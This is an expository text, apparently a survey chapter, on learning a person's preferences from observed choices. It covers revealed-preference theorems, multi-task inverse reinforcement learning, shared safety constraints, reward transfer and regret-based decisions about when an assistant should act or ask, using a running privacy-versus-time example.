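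A similar result holds for predictions. For any closed and bounded range of positive prices and any margin of error, after enough choices, every bundle the person could still consistently choose at any prices in that range lies within the margin of the one they will choose. The learner can calculate the current margin of error from the data, so it doesn't need to know in advance how many choices it will take.

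### Choices between two options

An assistant often observes simpler choices, such as whether to accept an app's offer. Chambers and colleagues study a person who faces a growing list of such choices, each between two options. Their theorem covers lotteries, payments over time and menus as well as bundles of goods. They make three assumptions, apart from a technical condition on the set of options.

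The first condition is that every preference relation in the learner's class is locally strict. Whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options x′ and y′, as close as we like to x and y respectively, such that x′ is strictly better than y′. If more is always better, adding a tiny amount to x is enough. Total indifference violates this condition because no small change to the options produces a strict preference.

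The second assumption is that the class is closed, meaning that if a sequence of preference relations in the class converges, its limit is also in the class. The positive numbers are not a closed set, since 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are all positive but converge to zero, which is not.

Finally, the experiment has to be exhaustive. Its options must eventually come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and the person must eventually choose between every two of its options.

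By the theorem, if some preference relation in the class fits the data at every stage, then every way of picking a relation that fits leads to the same limit. If the person has a preference relation in the class, that relation is the limit. The learner therefore doesn't need a clever rule for choosing among the candidates, because their differences vanish as the data grow.

The key lemma is that two different locally strict preference relations cannot both fit all the choices in an exhaustive experiment. Suppose Ann thinks x is at least as good as y, while Ben strictly prefers y to x. By continuity, Ben also strictly prefers any option close enough to y to any option close enough to x. By local strictness, those options include a pair on which Ann's preference is strict and opposite to Ben's. By continuity again, the two disagree about all pairs close enough to that one. An exhaustive experiment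 eventually includes such a pair, and whatever the person chooses, either Ann's preferences or Ben's fail to fit.

Each new choice can only remove preference relations from the fitting set, so each fitting set contains the next. Because the class is closed, these sets share at least one member if none is empty, and by the lemma they share at most one. *Preference Identification*, an earlier version of the work, states a similar result for preferences under which more is better. Either no preference relation in the class eventually fits, or the greatest distance between any two that fit shrinks to zero.

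Surprisingly, the theorem holds even though each choice shows only that the chosen option is at least as good as the other, so a tie always remains possible.

### Fitting every choice and converging on the wrong preference

Chambers and colleagues give a simple example of what goes wrong when the class is not closed. Let the options be the numbers from 0 to 1. We can think of them as the share of a person's details that a service keeps private, where the person always prefers a larger share. The learner allows any locally strict preference relation, and the experiment never offers exactly 0.

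Now consider a utility function shaped like a lopsided V. It gives a score of 1 to keeping nothing private, falls in a straight line to 0 at a share of 1/n, and then rises in a straight line back to 1 when everything is private. With n = 10, the lowest point is at 0.1:

| Share kept private | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score when n = 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

If the smallest share on offer so far is 0.1, this function fits every choice, because from 0.1 upwards a larger share always scores higher. If a later choice includes a share of 0.05, the function with n = 10 no longer fits, but the one with n = 20 does. Some function of this kind will fit all the choices the learner sees, however many there are.

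As n grows, these preferences converge to the wrong limit, which ranks all the positive shares correctly but treats 0 as exactly as good as every other option. An assistant that relied on this limit would treat keeping everything private and giving everything away as equally good. The limit is not locally strict, since the person prefers the larger of any two different positive shares, however close one of them is to 0. It therefore lies outside the learner's original class, so that class is not closed.

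Offering the person a choice that includes 0 would rule out these particular functions but not solve the general problem. Chambers and colleagues show that, whatever the person's true preferences and whichever options the experiment offers, there are locally strict preferences that fit every choice and yet converge to total indifference. For example, a utility function could rank all the tested options correctly but zigzag between high and low values in the gaps between them. As more options are tested, the gaps shrink, and the zigzags can narrow to match. Eventually there are high and low values arbitrarily close to every option, so the limiting preference is indifferent between all options.

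More varied choices are therefore not enough unless the learner also limits the class of utility functions, for example by requiring that utility rise with minutes and privacy. If the person chooses (6, 4) over (9, 1), every such function must score any bundle larger than (6, 4) above any bundle smaller than (9, 1). Each choice then restricts the scores over whole regions, and the scores cannot fall as minutes or privacy increase.

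Even then, the limit can be intransitive when each of the fitting preferences is transitive, as Chambers and colleagues show by adapting an example from Grodal. They avoid the problem by fixing two positive numbers, a and b, and requiring each extra unit of a good to add at least a and at most b to the person's utility.

A stricter class can also reduce the range of options the learner has to test. In general, if no task offers more than 20 minutes, the theorem guarantees nothing about a task that offers 60. But for someone who ranks lotteries by their expected utility, choices from a small region of lotteries determine the ranking of all lotteries. The same is true of a person whose utility is m + wk, because w is the same whether the amounts are large or small. An assistant that extends what it has learned to unfamiliar tasks always relies on some assumption like this.

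### From rankings to utilities

An assistant can use a ranking to find the best option, but it needs a utility function to work out how much the person loses if it picks the second best. A sequence of utility functions can converge to the wrong preferences even when every function in it ranks the options correctly. For example, the functions (m + 12k)/n for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on all rank bundles in the same way, but as n grows, the utility of every bundle approaches zero, and the limit represents a person who is indifferent between all bundles.

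Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering Utility*, construct a similar sequence for expected utility in which every function has the same overall size, so rescaling each one to a standard size is not enough. They instead fix the scale at two outcomes whose ranking is known beforehand. For gambles over sums of money, they set the utility of the lowest possible sum to 0 and the highest to 1, and prove that if the preferences converge, so do the utility functions.

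For example, suppose the sums range from $0 to $100, and the person finds $40 for certain exactly as good as a 60% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. Then the utility of $40 is 0.6. That number describes how the person ranks gambles, so a learner whose rankings become accurate will also get the number right. This works because we can assume that everyone prefers more money to less. If we didn't know in advance which direction was better, the two ends of the scale would have no fixed meaning.

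The result covers many theories of how people deal with uncertain events. In the standard theory, for instance, the learner recovers both the person's attitude to risk and the probabilities they assign to events. *Recovering Utility* also shows that a suitable series of choices between two gambles will make the preferences converge in the first place, provided the learner can tell when the person is indifferent.

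We can also put bundles of goods on a fixed scale by scoring each bundle as the number t for which (t, t) would be equally good. If the person's utility is the smaller of m + 2k and 2m + k, then (5, 2) is as good as (3, 3), so its score is 3. These scores also become accurate as the rankings become accurate. But we cannot tell from choices between bundles whether going from 3 to 4 on this scale matters to the person as much as going from 8 to 9, so differences between scores are harder to interpret than they are for gambles.

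### Why the theorems give no number of tasks

All these results describe what happens as the number of choices grows without limit. We can't use them to work out how many choices are enough. An exhaustive experiment would still be exhaustive if we added a million identical visits to the hotel at the beginning, so the convergence theorem guarantees nothing about what the learner knows after the first million tasks.

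Kübler and colleagues also note that, under their theorem, some finite number of choices is enough to reveal which of two bundles a person prefers, unless the person is indifferent between them. That number depends on the pair and can be arbitrarily large when the two bundles are almost equally good, so no number of choices fixed in advance lets the learner rank every pair.

The learner needs further restrictions on the class and on how tasks arise to get a number of examples that is enough for every person in the class. Kübler and colleagues cite Beigman and Vohra's finding that the set of possible demand functions is otherwise too rich for any fixed number of examples to guarantee a given accuracy, and that a Lipschitz condition removes this obstacle. Chambers and colleagues study people who sometimes choose by mistake, and they too obtain a rate of convergence only when the class of preferences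 is simple enough.

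## Separating common values from the goal of each task

Amin and colleagues write the person's reward in task t as θ + R_t, where θ is the common component and R_t is the task goal. In their driving example, R_t rewards the car for parking, and θ covers the principles of good driving, such as courtesy towards pedestrians. They assume that the learner knows R_t and must infer θ, because it is much easier to write down what counts as parking than what counts as driving well.

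In the running example, suppose θ subtracts w minutes for each detail the person shares, and R_t adds the minutes the task saves in return. The person shares a detail when it saves more than w minutes. An assistant that knows θ can add it to the goal of a new task and work out what to do without seeing the person do it.

### Why unknown goals hide the common component

Now suppose the learner doesn't know the task goals either. Take any function c that gives each state a number, add it to θ and subtract it from every R_t:

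(θ + c) + (R_t − c) = θ + R_t for every task t

The total reward in every task is unchanged, so the person behaves the same way, and we cannot tell whether the common component is θ or θ + c, however many tasks we observe.

For example, Ann has a lasting concern for privacy and would give up to 12 minutes to keep a detail private, while the only goal of each of her tasks is to save time. Ben has no lasting concern for privacy, but the goal of every task he has faced so far happened to include keeping details private, also valued at 12 minutes per detail. Ann and Ben behave identically in all those tasks. If a new task's only goal is to save time, and revealing a detail would save 10 minutes, Ann will refuse to reveal it and Ben will agree.

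Economists have met the same obstacle when people's tastes change over time. Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, write the utility of a bundle q at time t as v(q) + α_t·q. The base utility v stays fixed, and each number in α_t raises or lowers the person's taste for one good. If every taste can shift every time, some set of shifts will rationalise any finite list of choices. Shifts in the taste for a single good are enough, as long as the person never chooses the same quantity of that good twice.

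This works because a change in taste affects choice in the same way as a change in price. No single increasing utility function can explain the person who chose (2, 4) at the hotel, where the price of a detail was 2, and (4, 2) at the clinic, where it was 1. Either of two changes in taste would make these choices consistent, but the choices do not show which one happened. The person may have cared less about privacy at the clinic, and acted as though the price of a detail there were above 2, or cared more about privacy at the hotel, and acted as though the price there were below 1.

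Adams and colleagues respond by looking for the smallest shifts in taste that fit the data, measured by the sum of their squares, with the first period's tastes as the baseline. They used this method to separate the effects of prices and tastes on the fall in British tobacco consumption since 1980, and found that tastes moved further away from tobacco among more highly educated people. The method gives a definite answer, but only by assuming that the first period's tastes are the common ones and that changes are as small as possible.

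### What a known goal provides

A learner that knows R_t cannot subtract c from it, so the ambiguity disappears. Amin and colleagues prove that two common components lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by the same number in every state, and adding such a constant never affects a choice.

A known goal also fixes the unit in which the learner measures θ. Doubling a whole utility function leaves every choice unchanged, but doubling θ while R_t stays the same can change which option a person prefers. If sharing a detail saves 15 minutes, someone whose θ counts sharing it as a loss of 12 minutes will share it, and someone whose θ counts it as a loss of 24 will not. The learner can therefore use their choices to measure θ in minutes, the unit of this task's goal.

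If the learner can set the goals, it can measure θ to any precision. Someone who shares a detail for 16 minutes but not for 8 has a w between 8 and 16, and an offer of 12 minutes would halve that range. Amin and colleagues describe an algorithm that does this for all states at once. In each state, the person can either stay or move to a reference state with a reward of zero, and the learner adjusts that state's R_t until it finds the point at which the person switches. They also bound how many times a learner that does not choose the tasks can surprise the person.

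When every goal is zero, the learner can still identify θ by changing the environment instead of the goal. The unit of θ is then arbitrary, because doubling θ doubles the entire reward.

This depends on getting the goals right. Suppose the assistant's designer counts the minutes each service saves but forgets that typing in a detail takes 2 minutes. The assistant will then conclude that a person values privacy at 14 minutes per detail when the true value is 12. The two errors cancel as long as new tasks also involve typing. But if the person gets a phone that fills in details automatically, the assistant will refuse to give one detail to save 13 minutes, though the person would have agreed to it.

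### When the common component is a limit

Some values work more like rules than like quantities to trade off. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a friend who avoids breaking your plates whether making toast or washing up in your kitchen. The paper assumes that an expert maximises a known task reward while keeping an unknown cost below a limit, and that the cost function is the same in every task. If the expert passes up behaviour that would have earned more reward, that behaviour probably breaks the limit.

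A single task gives poor evidence about such a limit. The learner could explain the expert's behaviour perfectly by assuming that everything the expert did not do is forbidden, including many harmless actions that were no use in that task. Other tasks give the expert reasons to take some of these actions, and when the expert takes them, the learner can see that they are allowed.

Kim and colleagues' algorithm alternates between two steps. For each task, it trains a simulated agent to earn as much reward as it can under the current estimate of the constraint. It then uses the data from all tasks together to change the estimate so that it penalises what these agents do but the experts don't.

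They tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, where it could walk through walls but incurred a penalty for doing so. The learner saw experts perform ten tasks with different routes but was not told where the walls were. When trained on only one task, it inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training a separate network on each task and combining the ten results also failed. A single network trained on all ten tasks recovered most of the maze, and agents that used this network matched the experts in reward and safety.

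To determine the cost function exactly, up to scale, the learner would need as many expert policies as there are state-action pairs, which is 400 for a task with 100 states and 4 actions. None of these policies can be a mixture of the others, and in each one the limit must have stopped the expert from earning more. Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery too strict a goal, since a learner doesn't need to know the cost of going somewhere it has no reason to go in any task.

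A limit can also conflict with the additive model. Suppose a person shares their address with an online shop for at most half of their orders. Sharing it saves 10 minutes per order at one shop and 30 at another, and they share it for exactly half of their orders at each. If θ subtracted a fixed number of minutes each time, they would always share when the saving was larger than this penalty and never when it was smaller. They would be willing to share half the time only if the penalty equalled the saving, so it would have to be 10 minutes at the first shop and 30 at the second.

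*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that even when the learner knows the task rewards, there may be no single penalty that explains the behaviour of people who share a constraint. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the size of the penalty differ from task to task.

Lindner and colleagues go further and assume that the learner doesn't know the task rewards at all. Their method relies on the fact that if two policies each keep the average of some quantity within a limit, any mixture of them does too. Suppose one demonstration saves an average of 20 minutes and keeps 4 details private, and another saves 5 minutes and keeps 9 private. If both respect a limit that is linear in minutes and details, so does a policy that averages 12.5 minutes and 6.5 details. The learner treats every mixture of the demonstrations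 as safe and everything else as forbidden. It cannot safely allow any other policy, because some combination of constraints and task rewards would fit all the demonstrations but forbid it.

This avoids the problem of unknown goals because the learner finds out only that certain behaviour lies within the limit, not where the limit is.

Lindner and colleagues tested the mixture method in simulated 10-by-10 grids, where constraints limited how often an agent could visit certain cells. The method consistently produced safe policies, while all three IRL-based methods they compared it with broke the constraints. One of those three knew the true task rewards and added a single learned penalty to each, as in the additive model.

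Lindner and colleagues also used a driving simulator, where the learner saw cars turn left and right at a junction and then had to drive straight on. Cars trained with the mixture method drove safely, and drove well after about 200 demonstrations. Cars trained by IRL usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and followed other vehicles too closely. The IRL cars broke more constraints when the task changed, which the researchers attribute to the learned penalty no longer being the right size.

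The mixture method is cautious because it confines the learner to combinations of past behaviour. Kim and colleagues object that such a learner may perform extremely badly in a new task. In the driving tests, the planner sometimes found no acceptable policy when the safe set was small, and the car waited at the junction.

### When the common component is a learned reward

In *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) return to the additive model with known goals. They argue that a camera could check whether a household robot has mopped the floor, but it would be much harder to specify everything else the robot should do along the way, such as handling fragile objects carefully, saving electricity and closing cupboard doors. They call the reward for this other behavior the common-sense reward.

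The method trains a network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from a learning agent's. The network's score is the known task reward plus a learned reward shared by all tasks. The agent learns to earn a high score, and training alternates between the network and the agent.

They tested it on a simulated robot arm with two very simple common-sense rewards. One rewarded the arm for moving at a speed close to 0.8, and the other for taking actions whose total size was close to 3. With only one task, the agent learned to behave like the expert, but a new agent trained from scratch on the reward the first agent had learned did not, even with the same task and target position. The learned speed reward had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true one.

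This can happen because the reward keeps changing while the agent learns. At each stage it only has to correct the agent's current mistakes, so the final version may not contain enough information to train a new agent from scratch. With only one task, the learned reward can also include features of how the expert does that task that are unrelated to common sense.

Varying the target within a task helped only a little. After the learner trained on five target positions for one task, new agents reached 82 to 93% of the desired speed on new targets for that task, but only 20 to 50% on other tasks. An agent with no common-sense reward reached about 40% on the task used in the final experiment, so what the learner had inferred was of little or no use on other tasks.

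In that final experiment, Glazer and colleagues trained the reward on six different tasks with five targets each, then used it to train an agent on a seventh task:

| Agent | Speed (target 0.8) | Success rate | Action size (target 3) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.81 | 100% | 2.95 | 100% |
| Task reward only | 0.32 | 100% | 1.57 | 100% |
| Task and common-sense rewards learned as one | 0.11 | 67.5% | 1.30 | 63.5% |
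| Known task reward plus learned common-sense reward | 0.69 | 98.9% | 2.75 | 99.9% |

The correlation between the learned and true speed rewards rose to 0.88. The agent in the third row did worst even though its learner had also seen expert demonstrations of the seventh task, which shows the benefit of separating the common reward from the task reward. But the experts in this study were programs that maximised the sum of these two rewards, so the results don't show whether people's values have that form.

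### Sharing data without a common component

A more recent paper, *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), pools data from many tasks without splitting the reward. Tran, Wan and colleagues give each task its own reward, and the tasks can belong to different people, such as commuters who differ in how much they care about speed, cost and crowding. They assume that behaviour in every task combines the same small set of patterns in different proportions.

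Separating common values from each task's goal mainly helps in situations that the task's own data do not cover. If one commuter has never used a station, the learner can still estimate how they would behave there from the behavior of commuters who have. This requires that enough commuters have used the station and that their preferences vary enough to reveal the effect of every shared pattern there.

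Tran and colleagues tested the method in three simulated environments, with 128 tasks and 500 recorded decisions per task. They measured the correlation between the learned and true rewards in states missing from a task's own data. The correlation was 0.88 for highway driving, 0.53 for navigating four rooms and 0.78 for recommending content. A similar method that learned each task separately scored 0.74, 0.39 and 0.18. Fitting one reward to all the data did poorly because the tasks had different rewards.

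The method does not reveal which part of the reward is common. Suppose the reward in task i is b₀ + wᵢb₁, where b₀ and b₁ are shared patterns and wᵢ is the task's weight on b₁. The learner could also write it as (b₀ + b₁) + (wᵢ − 1)b₁, which has the same total but a different common part. Even to find the total, the learner has to know a weighted average of the rewards of the actions in each state, and this average has to be the same in all tasks.

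The method can therefore predict how a person would pursue a familiar goal in a changed environment. For a new goal, it needs demonstrations to estimate the new weights, whereas a learner that already has θ can add it to the new goal straight away.

### Testing whether choices share a utility function

The methods above assume that the tasks have something in common. Economists' simplest test of this is to pool the choices from all tasks and check GARP, as with the hotel and the clinic. If the pooled choices violate GARP, no single increasing utility function over the listed goods can explain them all.

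The tasks' budget sets can differ in shape, since GARP extends to curved budgets. However, Dziewulski and colleagues cite a finding by Polisson and Quah that someone who maximises utility can violate GARP when goods come only in whole units. Money left over may be too little to buy another unit, so an option that costs slightly less is not necessarily worse. A learner that pools choices about indivisible details has to allow for this.

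A pooled test is too strict if the person's utility also depends on things that differ between tasks. The learner may need only minutes and privacy to be weakly separable from everything else. Utility then has the form U(x, s(y)), where y contains minutes and privacy, s is a sub-utility function that scores them, and x contains everything else.

Varian (1983), in *Non-parametric Tests of Consumer Behaviour*, worked out how to test for it. Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2011), in *Revealed Preference tests for Weak Separability*, set out his conditions. Let q_t be the prices of the goods in y. There must be numbers S_t and δ_t, with every δ_t above zero, such that for every pair of tasks t and s

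S_s ≤ S_t + δ_t · q_t·(y_s − y_t)

These are the Afriat inequalities for y alone. The learner then treats S_t as the quantity of an extra good with price 1/δ_t, and the choices of x and this extra good must satisfy GARP.

Varian's test checks GARP for all the goods, then for the goods in y, and then for x together with one particular set of values for S_t and δ_t. If the choices fail either of the first two checks, they are not weakly separable. If they fail only the third, they may still be weakly separable, because other values of S_t and δ_t might have passed. Cherchye and colleagues cite simulations in which the test often rejects choices that are weakly separable.

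Passing the first two steps isn't enough either, as Quah (2014), in *A test for weakly separable preferences*, points out. For example, suppose some services also offer calls with an adviser. In this table, each bundle lists calls, minutes saved and details kept, in that order:

| Prices | Chosen bundle | Cost | Bundle passed up | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2, 1) | (1, 3, 4) | 15 | (0, 5, 4) | 14 |
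| (3, 1, 3) | (0, 5, 4) | 17 | (1, 4, 3) | 16 |
| (5, 1, 2) | (2, 4, 3) | 20 | (1, 4, 5) | 19 |
| (3, 3, 1) | (1, 4, 5) | 20 | (2, 3, 4) | 19 |

The four choices satisfy GARP, both for all three goods and for minutes and details alone. But the first two rows form a chain that ranks (1, 3, 4) above (1, 4, 3), so with one call the person prefers 3 minutes and 4 details to 4 minutes and 3 details. The last two rows show the opposite preference with two calls, so no single sub-utility over minutes and details can explain both preferences.

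Quah gives an exact test, which looks for a ranking of the observed combinations within each group of goods and a ranking of the whole bundles that are consistent with each other and with all the choices. The number of possible rankings is finite but grows very quickly. If the choices leave the order of 40 pairs of combinations open, there can be about a trillion ways to order them, and ordering one pair may create a conflict elsewhere.

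Cherchye and colleagues prove that testing weak separability is NP-complete, so no algorithm can do it in time polynomial in the size of the data unless P = NP. Echenique (2014), in *Testing for separability is hard*, shows that this is true even with only nine goods.

These results concern the hardest cases. Cherchye and colleagues turn the test into an integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, and apply it to Spanish household data. Gauthier and colleagues show that the test is easier to compute if the person's choices change smoothly with prices and if the test is allowed to occasionally reject someone whose preferences are separable.

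### When values depend on the task

Privacy may matter more to someone when they see a doctor than when they shop. Suppose keeping a detail private is worth 40 minutes to them at the doctor and 12 minutes in a shop. An assistant assumes the additive model with one value of w for all details, and it knows how many minutes each task saves.

If the shop offers 20 minutes for a detail, the person accepts, so w can be at most 20. If the clinic offers 30 minutes, the person refuses, so w must be at least 30. No value of w fits both choices, so the assistant learns that its model is wrong. But if the shop had offered only 10 minutes, the person would have refused both offers. The assistant would then conclude that w is at least 30 everywhere, and when the shop later offered 20 minutes, it would refuse on the person's behalf, leaving them worse off by the equivalent of 8 minutes.

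Describing the options more finely is one way to repair the model. If θ subtracts 12 minutes for a shopping detail and 40 for a medical one, it is again the same in every task. In Amin and colleagues' model, θ can give a different score to every state, so this only requires states that record what kind of detail the person has shared. But the assistant then has to learn more numbers. If every task had its own kind of detail, the additive model would fit any set of consistent choices within each task but predict nothing about the next task.

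The assistant could instead put the extra 28 minutes into the goal of the medical task. This works if whoever writes the goal knows how much more medical privacy matters. If they don't, part of the task goal is unknown, and the assistant can no longer tell that part from the common component.

Third, the person's values may keep their proportions but change in strength. Suppose their home address is worth 12 minutes in a shop and their phone number 6, and in medical tasks these rise to 40 and 20. The person ranks combinations of the two the same way in both settings, as weak separability requires, but the additive model with a single θ fails. An assistant that knows the proportions would need to learn only one new number for each kind of task, much as Kim and colleagues' algorithm rescales a shared penalty. If the person cared more about their address than their phone number in shops, but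 the reverse in medical tasks, the ranking would change too, and the assistant would have to learn the two settings separately.

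## When the remaining uncertainty is small enough

However many tasks a learner has seen, its fitting set will usually still contain more than one utility function. Whether this matters depends on the standard we set. We could ask that the learner's estimate be close to the person's true utility, that it pick the same best action as the person in every task, or that its regret be low in every task it may face.

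An estimate can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose one private detail is really worth 12 minutes to the person:

| Estimated value of a detail | Tasks the learner faces | Close to the truth? | Same best action? | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 minutes | Any offer for one detail | Yes | Not always | 1 minute |
| 50 minutes | Offers of up to 10 minutes for one detail | No | Always | None |
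| 13 minutes | Any offer for 100 details | Yes | Not always | 100 minutes |

Low regret is the most useful standard for an assistant that acts on someone's behalf. Requiring the same best action is too strict, because it treats a wrong choice between two almost equally good options as a failure. Closeness alone guarantees little unless we also know how much is at stake.

Learning a reward close to the true one is still one way to achieve low regret. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) prove a regret bound that holds in every environment. On the scale used earlier, where the weights on all periods add up to 1, if the estimated reward is within δ of the true reward in every state, then the estimated value of any policy is within δ of its true value. A bad policy can therefore look at most δ better than it is, and the best policy at most δ worse, so the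 learner's regret is at most 2δ.

If no known task goal fixes the scale, the distance between two rewards can be misleading. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that multiplying a reward by a large number moves it far from the original without changing the ranking of policies, while 0.001R and −0.001R are very close but rank the policies in opposite orders. Their STARC distance removes the parts of each reward that don't affect the ranking, rescales what is left to a standard size, and then compares the two.

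"STARC: A General Framework for Quantifying Differences Between Reward Functions" proves that, in a given environment, regret is at most a fixed multiple of the STARC distance between two rewards, and that for some pair of policies it is at least another fixed multiple. These bounds cover choices between any two policies, so a small STARC distance is a stricter requirement than agreement on the best policy. Two rewards may both rank policy A first but disagree about B and C, which matters if the assistant cannot carry out A.

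### Differences that never matter

Amin and colleagues call two common components behaviourally equivalent if they lead to the same optimal policies for every environment and task goal. As the previous section noted, this is true exactly when the two differ by the same number in every state.

Any other difference will change which choice is best in some task. Suppose a week in which an online shop does not hold the person's address scores 0 under both θ and θ′, and a week in which it does scores −12 under θ and −15 under θ′. If a shop saves account holders 13.5 minutes a week, having an account is worth 1.5 minutes a week under θ and −1.5 under θ′, so opening one is the better choice only under θ.

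The general proof sets the task goal to −θ′. The total reward under θ′ is then zero everywhere, so every policy is optimal. Under θ the total reward is θ − θ′, and since this is not constant, it is higher in some state j than in another state i. Someone with the common component θ who can either stay in i or move permanently to j will strictly prefer to move, while someone with θ′ will be indifferent.

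Amin and colleagues conclude that a learner only needs to find the right equivalence class, since the remaining ambiguity has no practical consequences.

### Differences that matter in a new environment

In a single fixed environment, many more rewards are equivalent. Potential shaping, described in the first section, produces them by adding γ times some function h of the next state and subtracting h of the current state. The function h is called the potential.

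The two rewards in the first section's shop example differ in this way. One subtracted 9 minutes when the person handed over their address, and the other subtracted 1 minute in each later week. To get from the first to the second, let h be 10 while the shop holds the address and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9:

- When the person hands over the address, shaping adds 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, which cancels the one-off penalty.
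- In each later week, shaping adds 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, which creates the weekly penalty.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers people whose choices are partly random but favour better actions. If the environment and starting conditions are fixed, even complete knowledge of such a person's behaviour identifies the reward only up to potential shaping and changes to the reward in situations that have zero probability.

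The situations that never arise cause trouble when the environment changes. If a shop deletes the address after a week, shaping adds 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 in the week of the deletion. Discounted by one week, this is −9, so a learner that includes it will still match the one-off penalty. But a learner trained only on shops that keep addresses for ever has no evidence for the −10. It could equally well assign the week of the deletion the same 1-minute cost as any other week, and handing over the address would then cost only 0.9 minutes in total.

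Skalse and Abate prove a general result of this kind for rewards that can depend on the current state, the action and the next state. Under each of the three most common models of how people choose, rewards that fit the observed behaviour can disagree about the best policy in a new environment if its transition probabilities differ at all from the old environment's. The STARC distance between these rewards in the new environment can be as large as the scale allows, even if the two environments differ in only one state.

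The same thing happens if the discount factor changes. For someone less patient, with γ = 0.5, the weekly penalties add up to 1 minute instead of 9.

Any claim that a learned reward is accurate enough must therefore specify the environments it covers. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) define a learned reward as ε-transferable to a set of environments if, in every environment in the set, the optimal policy for the learned reward has regret at most ε under the true reward. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) used a stricter definition, which requires the learned and true rewards to have the same optimal policy in every environment in the set. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow a margin of error because exact transfer is unrealistic with a finite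 number of demonstrations.

Suppose the true reward is the one-off penalty of 9 minutes, and the learner has settled on a penalty of 1 minute for every week that a shop holds the address. This estimate transfers exactly to all shops that keep addresses forever. If the set also includes shops that delete them after a week, the estimate is only 8.1-transferable, because in the worst case the assistant hands over the address to save 0.9 minutes and incurs the 9-minute penalty.

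A reward that fits behaviour almost perfectly in two environments can transfer badly to a third. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states, which we can think of as the expert's details being private or shared. The expert gets a reward of 1 for each period in which the details are private. In one environment, the details end up shared 75% of the time whatever the expert does. In the other, they end up shared about 25% of the time, and the expert's actions make only a tiny difference.

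Because the expert has so little influence, the exact opposite of the true reward also explains both sets of behaviour very well. In a new environment where the expert can protect private details, an assistant with the reversed reward reveals them whenever it can. Its regret is about 4.81, or nearly five periods' worth of privacy.

### When to act and when to ask

A learner can work out its worst-case regret in a new task before it acts. Suppose past tasks have shown that keeping a detail private is worth w hours to the person, where w is between 0.2 and 0.5. A new service would save the person one hour in return for k details, so accepting is better than refusing by 1 − kw hours.

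| Details requested (k) | Advantage of accepting if w = 0.2 | Advantage of accepting if w = 0.5 | Largest regret from accepting | Largest regret from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 6 | −0.2 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

If the service wants one detail, accepting is best for every w in the range, so the assistant can accept. If it wants six, the assistant can safely refuse. At three details, accepting is best for some values of w that fit and refusing is best for others. Accepting could lose the person half an hour, and refusing could lose them 24 minutes. If the assistant can't ask, it should refuse, because the worst-case loss is smaller. If a question would take the person only a minute, it should ask.

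The answer doesn't have to reveal w exactly. If the assistant learned only that w is at least 0.3, it could refuse every trade of three details for an hour, with a regret of at most 0.1 hours.

We can also work out how narrow the range has to be. If the assistant uses the midpoint as its estimate, the error is at most half the width of the range, and regret is at most this error times the number of details at stake. With a range of 12 to 30 minutes, regret is at most 9 minutes for one detail and 90 minutes for ten. To keep regret within 2 minutes in every task with one detail at stake, the range must be at most 4 minutes wide.

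*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes the same approach for reward learning in general. Lazzati and Metelli note that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the fitting set and act as if it were the true one. In the example, a method that happened to pick w = 0.2 would hand over three details without any sign that this was risky. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the action whose largest possible loss over the fitting set is smallest. They call that loss the uninformativeness of the data for the decision, and if it is too large, the learner needs more data.

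They also provide an algorithm for estimating how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. It finds the lowest and highest values that any fitting reward gives to the difference between the two policies, and reports the midpoint. The error is at most half the distance between the extremes. When the service requires three details, the advantage of accepting is between −0.5 and 0.4, so the algorithm would report −0.05, with an error of at most 0.45.

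In a small simulation, Alice preferred one way of driving down a road to another by 0.39. The algorithm had six pieces of information about her preferences, which meant the difference could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. It reported 0.2, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary reward function that fit the data could have been wrong by up to 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the data still did not establish which way of driving Alice preferred.

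Lazzati and Metelli prove that when the algorithm has to estimate behaviour and environments from samples, its error exceeds the uninformativeness by at most a chosen margin, with high probability. The guarantee requires enough samples and at least one reward that satisfies all the constraints with room to spare.

The guarantee covers the worst reward in the fitting set, but it doesn't hold if the set leaves out the true reward. If the person had once accepted an offer by mistake and w was really 0.6, giving up two details for an hour would leave them 0.2 hours worse off, although the table shows no possible regret. The method also doesn't account for how likely each value is. If the assistant had good reason to think w was almost certainly 0.2, accepting the request for three details would be better on average. Lazzati and Metelli focus on the worst case because they assume the learner knows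 only which rewards are possible.

### Testing whether an agent shares the values

Someone who knows their own values may want to check an already trained assistant. Brown and colleagues compare this to a driving test. They call a policy ε-value aligned in an environment if its regret is at most ε from every starting state. They look for the shortest test that detects agents that don't meet this standard.

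The test has to establish that the agent strictly prefers the person's best actions to the alternatives. Checking that the agent's reward fits the person's behaviour isn't enough, because an agent with a reward of zero everywhere would pass that check and might still do anything.

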